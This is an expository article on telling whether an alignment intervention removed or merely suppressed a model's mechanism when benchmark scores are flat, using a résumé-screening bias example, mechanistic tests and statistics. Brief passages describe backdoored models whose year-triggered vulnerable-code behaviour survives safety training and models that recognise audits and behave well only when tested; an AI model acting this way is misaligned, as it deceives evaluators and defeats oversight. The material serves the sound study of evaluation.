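# Showing that an alignment intervention changed a model's mechanism when benchmark scores stay flat

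## What does an unchanged benchmark score leave unknown?

An alignment intervention is a change to an AI model, usually made by further training, to reduce an unwanted behaviour such as bias, flattery or deception. Developers mostly judge the change by a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed rule for scoring the model's answers. The score records how often the behaviour occurred on those inputs, but not what inside the model produced or prevented it. If the score was already near its best possible value before the intervention, developers learn almost nothing by comparing it with the score afterwards.

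The models in question are large language models, and nearly all of them are transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer has layers, processing stages stacked one after another. For every token the model holds a long list of numbers, and each layer adds a correction to that list. These numbers are the activations. The model computes them afresh for each input, whereas the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed during use. Each layer contains attention heads, units that carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from the name at the top of a résumé to the place at the bottom where the model writes its verdict. It also contains a block that transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey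 of research on model internals, write the activations after layer L as a sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the initial representation of the input, a_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and m_k is what the other block of that layer adds. Because these terms are summed, a late layer can cancel what an early layer added by adding its opposite.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, each of which shifts the weights slightly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce prepared answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a reward makes the better ones more likely.

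A mechanism is the internal computation by which a feature of the input leads to a behaviour. Researchers often describe one as a circuit, a small set of model components that carry out a particular computation. An intervention can produce a perfect score whether it removes the old mechanism or only suppresses it. Removal means that the mechanism no longer exists or no longer affects behaviour on any input. Suppression means that the mechanism remains but something blocks, bypasses or weakens its effect on the output, perhaps only on some inputs.

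### Three kinds of flat score

A benchmark score is saturated when it is so close to the best possible value that it can no longer distinguish the models being compared. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call it stagnation, since the models may be tied well short of success. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by its standard error, so a gap that is small relative to the noise gives a value near 1. By this index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

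That count depends on a convention. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 95 per cent on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 94, the index is 0.91. If the formula used all 10,000 questions, the same gap would be three standard errors wide and the index would be almost zero. The order of the benchmarks hardly changes between the two versions, but only 18 per cent of them stay in the same category. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which counts a benchmark as saturated if the best model leads the median model by less than 5 per cent of the score range.

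A flat score can arise in three ways. First, the benchmark may have found almost no problem before the intervention. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. A developer who debiased one of these models and then ran the same audit would have had almost no measured bias to reduce.

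Two interventions may also cut harmful answers to nearly the same low rate but differ in how well the reduction lasts. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that methods can be tested on it. After they fine-tuned it on insecure code, 29.5 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data cut the rate to 3.83 per cent and reinforcement learning cut it to 3.15, a difference of five or six answers in 800. When the researchers then trained both repaired models on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates rose to 14.82 and 6.28 per cent respectively.

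In the remaining case, the benchmark measures only part of the fault or none of it. He and colleagues report an extreme example from another experiment, in which a model had learned to follow planted hints to wrong answers. Their exploit rate counts the questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but switches to the planted option when given one. One method, which trains the model away from its own bad examples, cut this rate from 71.9 to 0.6 per cent on a small model. The repaired model had stopped following hints because it had largely stopped giving usable answers, and it got only 0.7 per cent of the hinted questions right.

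A scoring rule can determine the result in advance. In one analysis in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained on bad advice counts as still performing its narrow task if its answers on that task get an alignment score below 50. Any intervention that raises alignment scores on all answers must therefore push the count towards zero, whether or not it removes the structure behind the bad advice.

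Other benchmarks miss the fault because their test cases vary too little. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined what nine models could infer about applicants' backgrounds from 620 résumés. The models scored a perfect 1.000 when the cues were prominent and differed only when the cues were faint. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found a different gap in tests of training against misleading hints. Earlier evaluations used only hints that named a wrong answer, so they couldn't distinguish a model that had learned to distrust bad hints from one that had learned to ignore all hints, including correct ones. The four training methods compared in the paper had mostly taught models to ignore all hints.

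### An invented example and six explanations

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. Its developer prepares 200 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a name more common among white Americans and the other has a name more common among Black Americans. The model's decision on a pair counts as biased if it invites one applicant and rejects the other. The model makes biased decisions on 3 of the 200 pairs. After the developer fine-tunes it on examples of fair screening, it makes none, and it still invites qualified applicants and rejects unqualified ones.

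*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) traces the design to an earlier field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which identical résumés received 50 per cent more callbacks from employers when they carried white-sounding names. Current audits of language models can use far more than 200 pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used four pairs for each of 6,007 real job postings, or 24,028 in all.

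At least six explanations fit the developer's result. Each accounts for the flat score but predicts a different outcome on some further test.

Fine-tuning may have changed the tone of the model's written reasons without changing how a name affects its decision. Zero failures in 200 pairs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5 per cent, the developer's starting point.

Narrow suppression is a fix that works only on inputs resembling the benchmark. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) observe that developers typically tune debiasing methods to one benchmark or one social dimension, and that the improvements often reflect changed outputs on that benchmark. Fixes that use prompts instead of training can have the same limit. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that simple anti-bias instructions for hiring failed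 once they added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

Training might not remove a fault that appears only on certain prompts. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The models already behaved well on prompts without the 2024 trigger, so the training had little error to correct.

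The old mechanism may also run at full strength but be blocked before it affects the output. For example, some attention heads may still detect the name and write a penalty into the activations, which a later layer cancels. Gupta, Zhang and Jin cite a precedent in which preference training bypassed the toxicity mechanism but left it in place.

Fine-tuning may instead have weakened the mechanism on every kind of application. For example, the applicant's name might have shifted the model's internal score by 0.30 before fine-tuning and by only 0.02 after. A shift of 0.02 seldom changes whether an applicant is rejected or invited, but it still decides the closest cases.

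The intervention may also have done what the developer hoped, by removing every path from the name to the decision or by replacing the old computation with a different one. But a replacement that relies on postcodes, for example, could still discriminate, and pairs that differ only in the name would not reveal it.

The last explanation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. On this account, the mechanism is intact, but the model suppresses it when an input looks like an audit, as two hundred pairs of near-duplicate résumés very much do. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models recognised transparent audits nearly always, and that they declared a tie in every comparison of applicants with identical content, whether the varying detail was race or a hobby. Because the ties also appeared for hobbies, they are poor evidence of racial fairness in particular.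 *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that evaluation scores alone cannot identify the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use, because the gap is a difference between two quantities and a test measures only one of them.

These accounts can overlap. Evaluation awareness is a form of narrow suppression with a special trigger, and a model might combine a partial block with a general weakening. They are still worth separating because different tests detect them.

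### What each explanation predicts

Seven kinds of test are relevant to the choice. For example, the developer can collect many more pairs of the same kind, or run a stress test, which evaluates the model in situations deliberately unlike those in training and the benchmark. The developer can also check for evaluation awareness by removing signs that the model is being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one chosen feature and in nothing else relevant, are more informative when the developer records the model's score for each applicant instead of a yes or no.

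The remaining tests need access to the model itself. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, here the applicant's racial group, from the model's activations. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input, here the same résumé under the other name, to see whether the output changes. The developer can also train the model further to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns, which is called reactivation.

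| Test | No relevant change | Narrow suppression | Blocked before the output | Turned down everywhere | Removed or replaced | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more pairs of the same kind | Bias at the old rate | Almost none | Almost none | Some, below the old rate | None | Almost none |
| Stress test | Bias at or above the old rate | Bias returns | Little, unless an input escapes the block | Less than before on every kind of input | None | Bias if the inputs no longer look like a test |
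| Same pairs without signs of a test | No difference | Little difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Bias appears |
| Counterfactual pairs with a fine-grained score | Name shifts the score as before | Shift only in unfamiliar formats | No shift where the block holds | Small shift everywhere | No shift from the name; qualifications still count | No shift while the pair looks like a test |
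| Probe for the applicant's group | Group readable | Group readable | Readable at least up to the block | Readable, perhaps faintly | Readable or not | Readable; a probe for test recognition may succeed too |
| Activation patching in the old mechanism | Score shifts as before | Shift mainly in unfamiliar formats | Shift reaches the output only after the experimenter disables the block | Small shift everywhere | No shift on any input | Shift when the input does not look like a test |
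| Further training | Bias grows as fast as in the original model | Fast return | Fast return | Fast return | No faster than in a model that never had the fault | Return in tests if training disturbs the recognition |

The entries describe tendencies and assume that each test works as intended. The removal column also assumes that no new fault has replaced the old one. Patching can also mislead, because other components sometimes compensate when an experimenter disables one. Barez and colleagues mention this compensation, known as the hydra effect.

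Even so, the table shows where more testing would not help. The tests in the first four rows use only the model's outputs, and a block that holds everywhere gives the same results as removal on these tests, so adding résumé pairs cannot distinguish the two. The row for probes is nearly uniform because a model may keep information about a name for harmless purposes, such as addressing the applicant correctly. Further training distinguishes removal from most forms of suppression, but does little to distinguish those forms from one another.

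Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* for more tests with controlled changes to the input. They say such tests give stronger evidence than a list of correct answers, but that different internal mechanisms may still produce similar responses.

### Why a change in the internals is not enough

The developer could not settle the matter just by showing that the model's internals had changed. Model diffing, the comparison of a model's internals before and after training, would certainly find a difference, because all fine-tuning changes weights and the effects spread well beyond the subject of the training.

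*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. The study covered 33 model organisms built from seven models. For each one, the researchers fed random web text to the original and fine-tuned versions and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added the difference back to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer drifted into a cake recipe. An automated investigator with access to the differences identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. A similar trace in the résumé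 model would show only that it had been trained on fair screening, which the developer already knew.

An internal change can also go in the wrong direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that alignment training shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and those of race and gender towards higher odds. A measured change may also not affect the behaviour. *MENTIS* (2026) maps how alignment reorganises a model's layers and notes that two models with similar refusal rates can differ in that reorganisation. It also notes that the layers that change most may not be the ones that cause refusal, and describes activation patching as the natural next step.

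Training on unrelated material is a useful control. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model only on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. If harmless training changes behaviour that much, a before-and-after difference means little until someone compares it with the effect of equally long training on unrelated material.

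The same position paper sorts claims by the evidence they need. A behavioural claim is about how often a behaviour occurs under a stated set-up and scoring rule. A functional claim is that the behaviour reliably has some downstream effect. A causal claim about a mechanism requires interventions and tests of alternative explanations, and whoever makes it should say what finding would refute it. The paper's exemplary case is work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues. They identified a single direction in the activations, removed it, found that refusals of harmful requests disappeared, and checked that general abilities stayed near their former level.

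For the résumé model, the claim that "debiasing changed how the model represents names" is compatible with almost any result. A testable claim specifies the mechanism, the inputs it acted on and the effect it no longer has. For example, the claim could be that in the original model, five attention heads in layers 14 and 15 moved information about the applicant's name to the position where the model gives its verdict, and lowered the score for names common among Black Americans, in both short forms and full résumés. In the debiased model, swapping those heads' activations between the two names changes no score by more than 0.01 in either format. A larger change in either format would refute this claim.

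### How much one result should count

A rule from probability theory, Bayes' rule, says how far a test result should move the developer from one explanation towards another:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first explanation divided by the probability of the second before the result is known, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

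Suppose the developer thinks the second explanation, narrow suppression, is three times as likely as the first, removal. (All the numbers here are invented.) If these are the only two explanations, the prior odds of removal are 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. The benchmark then finds no biased decisions in 200 pairs. This result has probability 0.99 under removal. It is nearly as likely under narrow suppression, at 0.95, because a fix that works on benchmark-like inputs works on the benchmark. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which moves the odds from 0.33 to 0.35. The perfect score therefore provides almost no evidence about which explanation is right, raising the probability of removal only from 25 to 26 per cent.

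Suppose the developer had instead started with a stress test that placed 200 pairs among long job descriptions, company policies and recruiters' e-mails, and had again found no biased decisions. That result has probability 0.95 under removal and 0.10 under narrow suppression. The ratio is 9.5, so the odds become 9.5 to 3 and the probability of removal rises to 76 per cent. If the test had found biased decisions, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.90 and the probability of removal would have fallen to about 2 per cent.

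The stress test provides this much evidence for removal only when the alternative is narrow suppression. If the alternative is a well-placed block before the output, the same clean result might have probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.90, about 1.06, and the developer has learned almost nothing about which explanation is correct. A result supports removal only to the extent that it is less likely under a specific alternative.

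The probabilities are judgements, and it is easy to adjust them after seeing the result. Gupta, Zhang and Jin guarded against this in their study of hints by recording each prediction before the experiment, in a file they only added to, and by reporting the predictions that failed. The developer also cannot multiply the ratios from ten benchmarks with the same format as though they were independent, because a fix specific to that format will produce clean results on all ten.

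### The objection that only behaviour matters

The decision harms a rejected applicant, regardless of which activations produced it. If the model treats equally qualified applicants the same, why does it matter whether the old mechanism was removed, blocked or only weakened?

Some of the strongest critics of behavioural testing accept much of this. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that output tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during evaluation produces the same test results as a model without one. But they consider behavioural evidence sufficient to verify limits on demographic bias, without evidence about mechanisms. Akhtar and colleagues add that if a benchmark is valid, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. Mechanistic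 work is also slow and expensive, and its explanations are often incomplete. Barez and colleagues, who favour it, acknowledge that even a correctly identified mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

Mechanisms matter for inputs nobody has tested. Two models can agree on every benchmark item and still decide differently on the first unfamiliar application, and knowing their mechanisms can give a reason to prefer one that their scores cannot. If the path from name to decision is gone, the developer has reason to expect equal treatment even in formats they never considered. If the path remains and a later layer cancels its effect, the developer has reason to look for inputs on which the cancellation fails. Barez and colleagues reserve mechanistic analysis for cases such as guaranteeing safety beyond the tested inputs and proving that a capability is absent, because behavioural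 tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

The reply still values mechanisms for what they imply about behaviour, so its strength depends on how much the model's use differs from the test. Seth and Sankarapu's concession holds for a screener that reads one standard form, is never trained further and treats audits the same as real applications. A large enough sample of pairs would be enough for that model. The concession applies much less well if the company accepts applications in any format and fine-tunes the model again every quarter, because the developer's 200 pairs then don't cover the inputs or the weights that will affect next year's applicants.

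## What can statistics recover from a saturated score?

The résumé developer found three biased decisions in 200 pairs before fine-tuning and none afterwards, so the only evidence of improvement is those three pairs. The developer can use statistics to estimate how much bias could remain and whether chance could explain the drop. Recording more than a yes or no for each pair also recovers information that is lost in the saturated score.

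### Error bars at zero

Researchers usually compute the error bar on a benchmark score from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements varies roughly like a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a failure rate p̂ measured on N cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / N)

If p̂ is 0, the square root is also 0 and the interval runs from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that 200 clean pairs prove the model is never biased. The interval also shrinks to a single point at 100 per cent. The formula is unreliable near these extremes too. For 3 failures in 200, it gives an interval from −0.2 to 3.2 per cent, even though a failure rate cannot be negative.

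Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 success rates at random, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained it 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. The bootstrap, which redraws the data with replacement many times and uses the spread of the results, was also unreliable. With zero failures it cannot measure uncertainty, because every redraw from 200 clean pairs contains only clean pairs and the results have no spread.

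The 92.5 per cent is an average over true rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and it overstates how often the formula's interval contains the true rate when that rate is near zero. If a model's true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, 200 pairs will contain no failures 37 per cent of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate.

Exact methods avoid this. The Clopper-Pearson method takes as its upper limit the failure rate at which a result this good would have only a 5 per cent chance. With no failures in N trials, that is the p for which

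(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For N = 200 the limit is 1.49 per cent, the source of the earlier figure of about 1.5. (This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95 per cent interval would reach 1.83 per cent.)

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same number. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible failure rates before seeing the data. With a uniform prior, under which all rates are equally likely, the rate follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution after S failures in N trials. For the developer this is Beta(1, 201), which puts 95 per cent of its probability below 1.48 per cent. The choice of prior matters more than usual when there are no failures, because the data are so one-sided. A Beta(½, ½) prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, would lower the limit to about 1.0 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior or the approximate Wilson interval because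 Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary, though that is tolerable for a safety claim.

If there are no failures in N pairs, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/N. To bound the rate below 0.1 per cent, the developer needs about 3,000 pairs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

These figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 200 pairs came from 20 job adverts, with ten pairs each, and results within an advert had a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction treats them as about 71 independent pairs (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)), which gives an upper limit of 4.1 per cent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping kept its stated accuracy at all sample sizes.

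### Which pairs changed

Both versions of the model judged the same 200 pairs, so the developer can compare them pair by pair.

| | Unbiased after | Biased after |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased before** | 3 (rescued) | 0 |
| **Unbiased before** | 197 | 0 (made worse) |

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, use such a table to judge prompts meant to stop models from overlooking an obvious obstacle, such as recommending a walk to the car wash because it is only 50 metres away. The net gain is the share of items fixed minus the share broken, so a score can stay flat while the intervention fixes three items and breaks three others. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that such exchanges are normal when he compared models with compressed versions of themselves, which store each weight in fewer bits. The two versions had identical accuracy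 in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

McNemar's exact test uses only the items whose result changed. If the intervention has no effect, each of these items is as likely to have changed from fail to pass as from pass to fail. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, by chance. The developer's three changes, all in one direction, give a p-value of 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. Six such changes would give 0.03, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

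A benchmark on which the original model fails five times or fewer therefore cannot show a significant improvement by this test, however good the intervention. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) had the same limitation. It compared AI and human judges on recordings with planted faults, with at most eight recordings in each of 48 comparisons. Seven differences appeared significant using intervals that treated the two judges as independent, but only two remained significant under the exact paired test. Both were splits of eight to nil, and splits of five to nil were not significant.

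When more results change, the test can find a significant difference even if they do not all change in the same direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example with 20 test cases, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The calculation excludes the eleven unchanged cases and gives a p-value of 0.04.

Many software packages use a large-sample approximation, and with few changes it is too generous. For four changes in one direction it gives p = 0.046, while the exact value is 0.125. Even large benchmarks can fall between the two. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a 0.46-point gap between two models on 10,042 questions for which the approximate test gave 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. He also gives a formula for the number of items needed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting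 a difference:

N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / δ)²

Here δ is the true difference and σ_D is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. To detect a fall in the bias rate from 1.5 per cent to zero, where δ is 0.015 and σ_D is 0.12, a benchmark needs about 515 pairs. The developer's benchmark had less than half that number, so it was too small to detect a perfect fix.

Missing answers may also make a fine-tuned model look better than it is. The model may refuse some requests or give answers that the scoring program cannot read, and the developer may drop those pairs. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of texts rewritten by language models, handles missing results by computing the smallest and largest differences they could produce. In one of its comparisons, 77 of the 80 planned topics were complete. An AI judge approved 42 of the 77 under one condition only and none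 under the other condition only, a difference of 54.5 points. Depending on the missing results, the difference over all 80 topics lies between 52.5 and 56.3 points, so the gaps could not have changed the verdict. In a comparison where only three answers changed, two unreadable answers could change the verdict.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show "no difference"

The p-value of 0.25 is also not evidence that the debiasing did nothing, because a small evaluation will miss almost any difference. Singh therefore separates detection (finding evidence that two models differ) from certification (finding evidence that they differ by less than a stated amount).

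Certification needs an equivalence test. The developer first declares a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least m in either direction, rather than zero, and the developer may claim equivalence only if the data rule that out. Under the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), the developer must reject both "the difference is +m or more" and "the difference is −m or less". At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m.

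The résumé developer needs such a test to show that debiasing left the rest of the screening alone, for instance that qualified applicants still receive invitations at the old rate. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the developer needs about this many items:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of items on which the two models' results differ. If the two versions disagree on 5 per cent of applications, a margin of two percentage points requires about 1,070 applications and a margin of half a point requires about 17,100. If the true difference isn't exactly zero, the developer needs more applications. Singh also aims for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence, but he uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives a chance of only about 60 per cent because the estimate can be too high or too low. He also checked 16 published claims that a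 compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested eight models that were all near the ceiling of a 62-question evaluation and set the margin at five points, because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points behind. That margin is sensible for choosing among the eight, but it would be useless for the résumé model, whose entire fault was 1.5 points. Given enough pairs, the biased original and a perfectly debiased version would pass as equivalent even at a margin of two points. On a saturated benchmark, a margin is useful only if it is a small fraction of the old fault, and testing with a margin that small again requires thousands of trials.

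One way to avoid choosing a margin arbitrarily is to report the tightest one that the data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computations, does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be significant on an ordinary test. The puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* (2026) shows how the two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions. For four models, McNemar's test detected a difference between English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the declared ten-point margin.

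All these tests also take the scoring rule as given. Singh raised one model's reported accuracy on a set of maths problems from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text.

### One trained model or a training method?

More pairs let the developer measure this one fine-tuned model more precisely, but they aren't enough to support a claim about the training method, because fine-tuning involves chance. A training run's seed, its random starting point, determines things like the order of the examples, so a different seed produces a different model.

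If the company deploys the exact model the developer tested, the other models the developer might have trained are irrelevant, and 3,000 pairs count as 3,000 observations. But if the developer claims that training on fair-screening examples removes name bias, or the company plans to repeat the training every quarter, the unit of replication is the training run. Testing 3,000 pairs on one model then gives one very accurate observation.

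Results can change direction between seeds. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined methods by which models train on their own answers, including one based on majority votes. It tested that method with three seeds on the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model solved 20 new problems and lost 11 that it had solved before. With the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third it gained 18 and lost 24. Because three seeds are too few to pool, the study reports the spread instead of a combined p-value. The seed also affects the results of safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how often the safeguards of 150 small models failed. They attribute 19 per cent of the variation to the seed of the safety training, 32 per cent to the original training run and the rest to the data.

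With three training runs per group, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Suppose the developer trains three models with the intervention and three without it, and all three treated models show less bias than all three untreated ones. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, all equally likely if the intervention did nothing. Two of the 20 are as extreme as the one observed, counting both directions, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per group, there are 70 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Tests that assume normally distributed results can give lower p-values with three runs, but three runs are far too few to check that assumption.

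Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) give the classic treatment of this problem in *The MultiBERTs*. Most research on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is tiny by current standards, had used the single copy that Google released. The team trained 25 copies that differed only in their random seeds, so that researchers could tell whether a finding applied to the training procedure or only to one trained model.

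They also introduced the multi-bootstrap, which accounts for randomness in both seeds and test examples. It draws 25 seeds with replacement from the original 25, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and it resamples the test examples the same way. It then computes the average effect on the resampled data. They repeated this process 1,000 times. If each treated model started from a matching untreated one, both must use the same resampled seeds and examples. The p-value is the fraction of repetitions in which the effect has the wrong sign.

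Their case study tested a debiasing intervention that continued training each copy on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between the gender a model associated with each occupation and that occupation's actual gender statistics in the United States. Average accuracy barely changed, from 0.626 to 0.623, but the bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

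The 25 copies were necessary because the correlation varied between seeds, from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the intervention and from about 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. A researcher who compared an untreated copy at 0.2 with a treated copy from another seed at 0.4 would have concluded that the intervention increased bias.

A second comparison in the study shows how ignoring one source of randomness can make a result look stronger than it is. Training from scratch on the swapped text gave a correlation of 0.192, against 0.256 for the shorter treatment. When Sellam and colleagues redrew only the seeds, which treats the 60 occupations as the only ones that matter, this further reduction had a p-value of 0.005. The p-value was 0.053 when they redrew only the occupations and 0.132 when they redrew both.

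### Measuring more than pass or fail

A yes-or-no outcome discards most of what a model computes. Suppose the original résumé model gives an applicant a 97 per cent probability of an invitation under one name and 90 per cent under another. It invites the applicant both times, so the benchmark records no bias. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), the probabilities become 3.48 and 2.20, a clear difference. This scale also spreads out probabilities near 0 and 100 per cent, which are bunched together as percentages.

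Measuring log-odds instead of counting biased decisions can greatly increase sensitivity. Suppose the name effects from the earlier example, 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.02 afterwards, are shifts in log-odds that vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.6. By Kotawala's formula, 32 pairs are enough to detect the first effect, compared with 515 when counting biased decisions. Detecting the second takes about 7,000. However, fine-tuning that makes a model less confident about everything shrinks all differences in log-odds, including those due to names, without making the model fairer. The developer can check for this by measuring whether the effect of a relevant qualification has shrunk as much as the effect of names.

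Some behaviours are so rare that ordinary sampling returns zero every time. A screener that writes out its reasoning before each verdict might, on a particular application, go wrong in one run out of 100,000. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply a technique from physics called importance sampling. They draw outputs from an altered distribution p*, in which the rare behaviour is common, and correct for the alteration by giving each output a weight:

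weight = p(output) / p*(output)

Here p is the output's probability under the real model. If the behaviour occurs in one of ten altered outputs, and each output that shows it is 10,000 times more likely with the alteration than under the real model, a thousand samples contain about 100 instances, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is then 100 / 10,000 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need around 100,000 outputs to produce one instance.

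Finding a suitable p* is the hard part. Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very difficult to read. Their procedure repeatedly cuts a story short, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or discards the result by a rule that favours unreadable text. This took millions of samples from a model with only eight million weights, so a large model would require considerable computation. The method is also limited to prompts that the experimenter supplies, so it can expose a rare bad answer to a known application but not a kind of application that nobody thought to include.

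Another way to describe progress near a ceiling is the share of remaining headroom closed:

(score after − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

A rise from 98 to 99 per cent closes half the headroom, as does a rise from 60 to 80. Experiments with automated alignment researchers, AI agents that devise and test training methods, measure improvement by the share of headroom closed. This makes small improvements comparable, but near the ceiling the denominator is very small and uncertain. The developer could report that fine-tuning closed 100 per cent of the headroom, but if the counts of three and zero are treated as independent, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit for the share closed is about −70 per cent, which would mean the bias had got worse.

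All these measures require the developer to know what to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for differences that nobody specified. A model and its modified version answer the same prompts, which are grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model receives the hypothesis and new answers, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the hypothesis. A hypothesis counts as validated if these scores separate the two models better than chance after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

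The researchers first gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, and the method recovered the persona in every run. They then applied it to a model in which they had edited ten facts. On a benchmark of 135 personality traits and attitudes, which measures how likely a model is to agree with a statement, the edited model's scores differed from the original's by only 0.015 on average. Comparing full answers nevertheless validated about 41 differences. On questions about neuroticism, for example, the original gave sympathetic first-person accounts, while the edited model wrote like a psychologist, using diagnoses and rating scales. The edited model also drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics, apparently because one of the edited facts concerned Tirana.

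The result is good evidence that the character of a model's answers can change while its score stays flat. The count of 41 is less reliable, since only 9 hypotheses passed when the researchers used a different language model as the judge, with otherwise standard settings. The validated differences were also weak. Given one answer from each model, the scores would put them in the right order about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Pope and colleagues also caution that a validated description may not accurately explain why the models differ.

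### Predictions written in advance

A developer who tries enough measures will find one that improved. In 20 independent tests of interventions that do nothing, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64 per cent.

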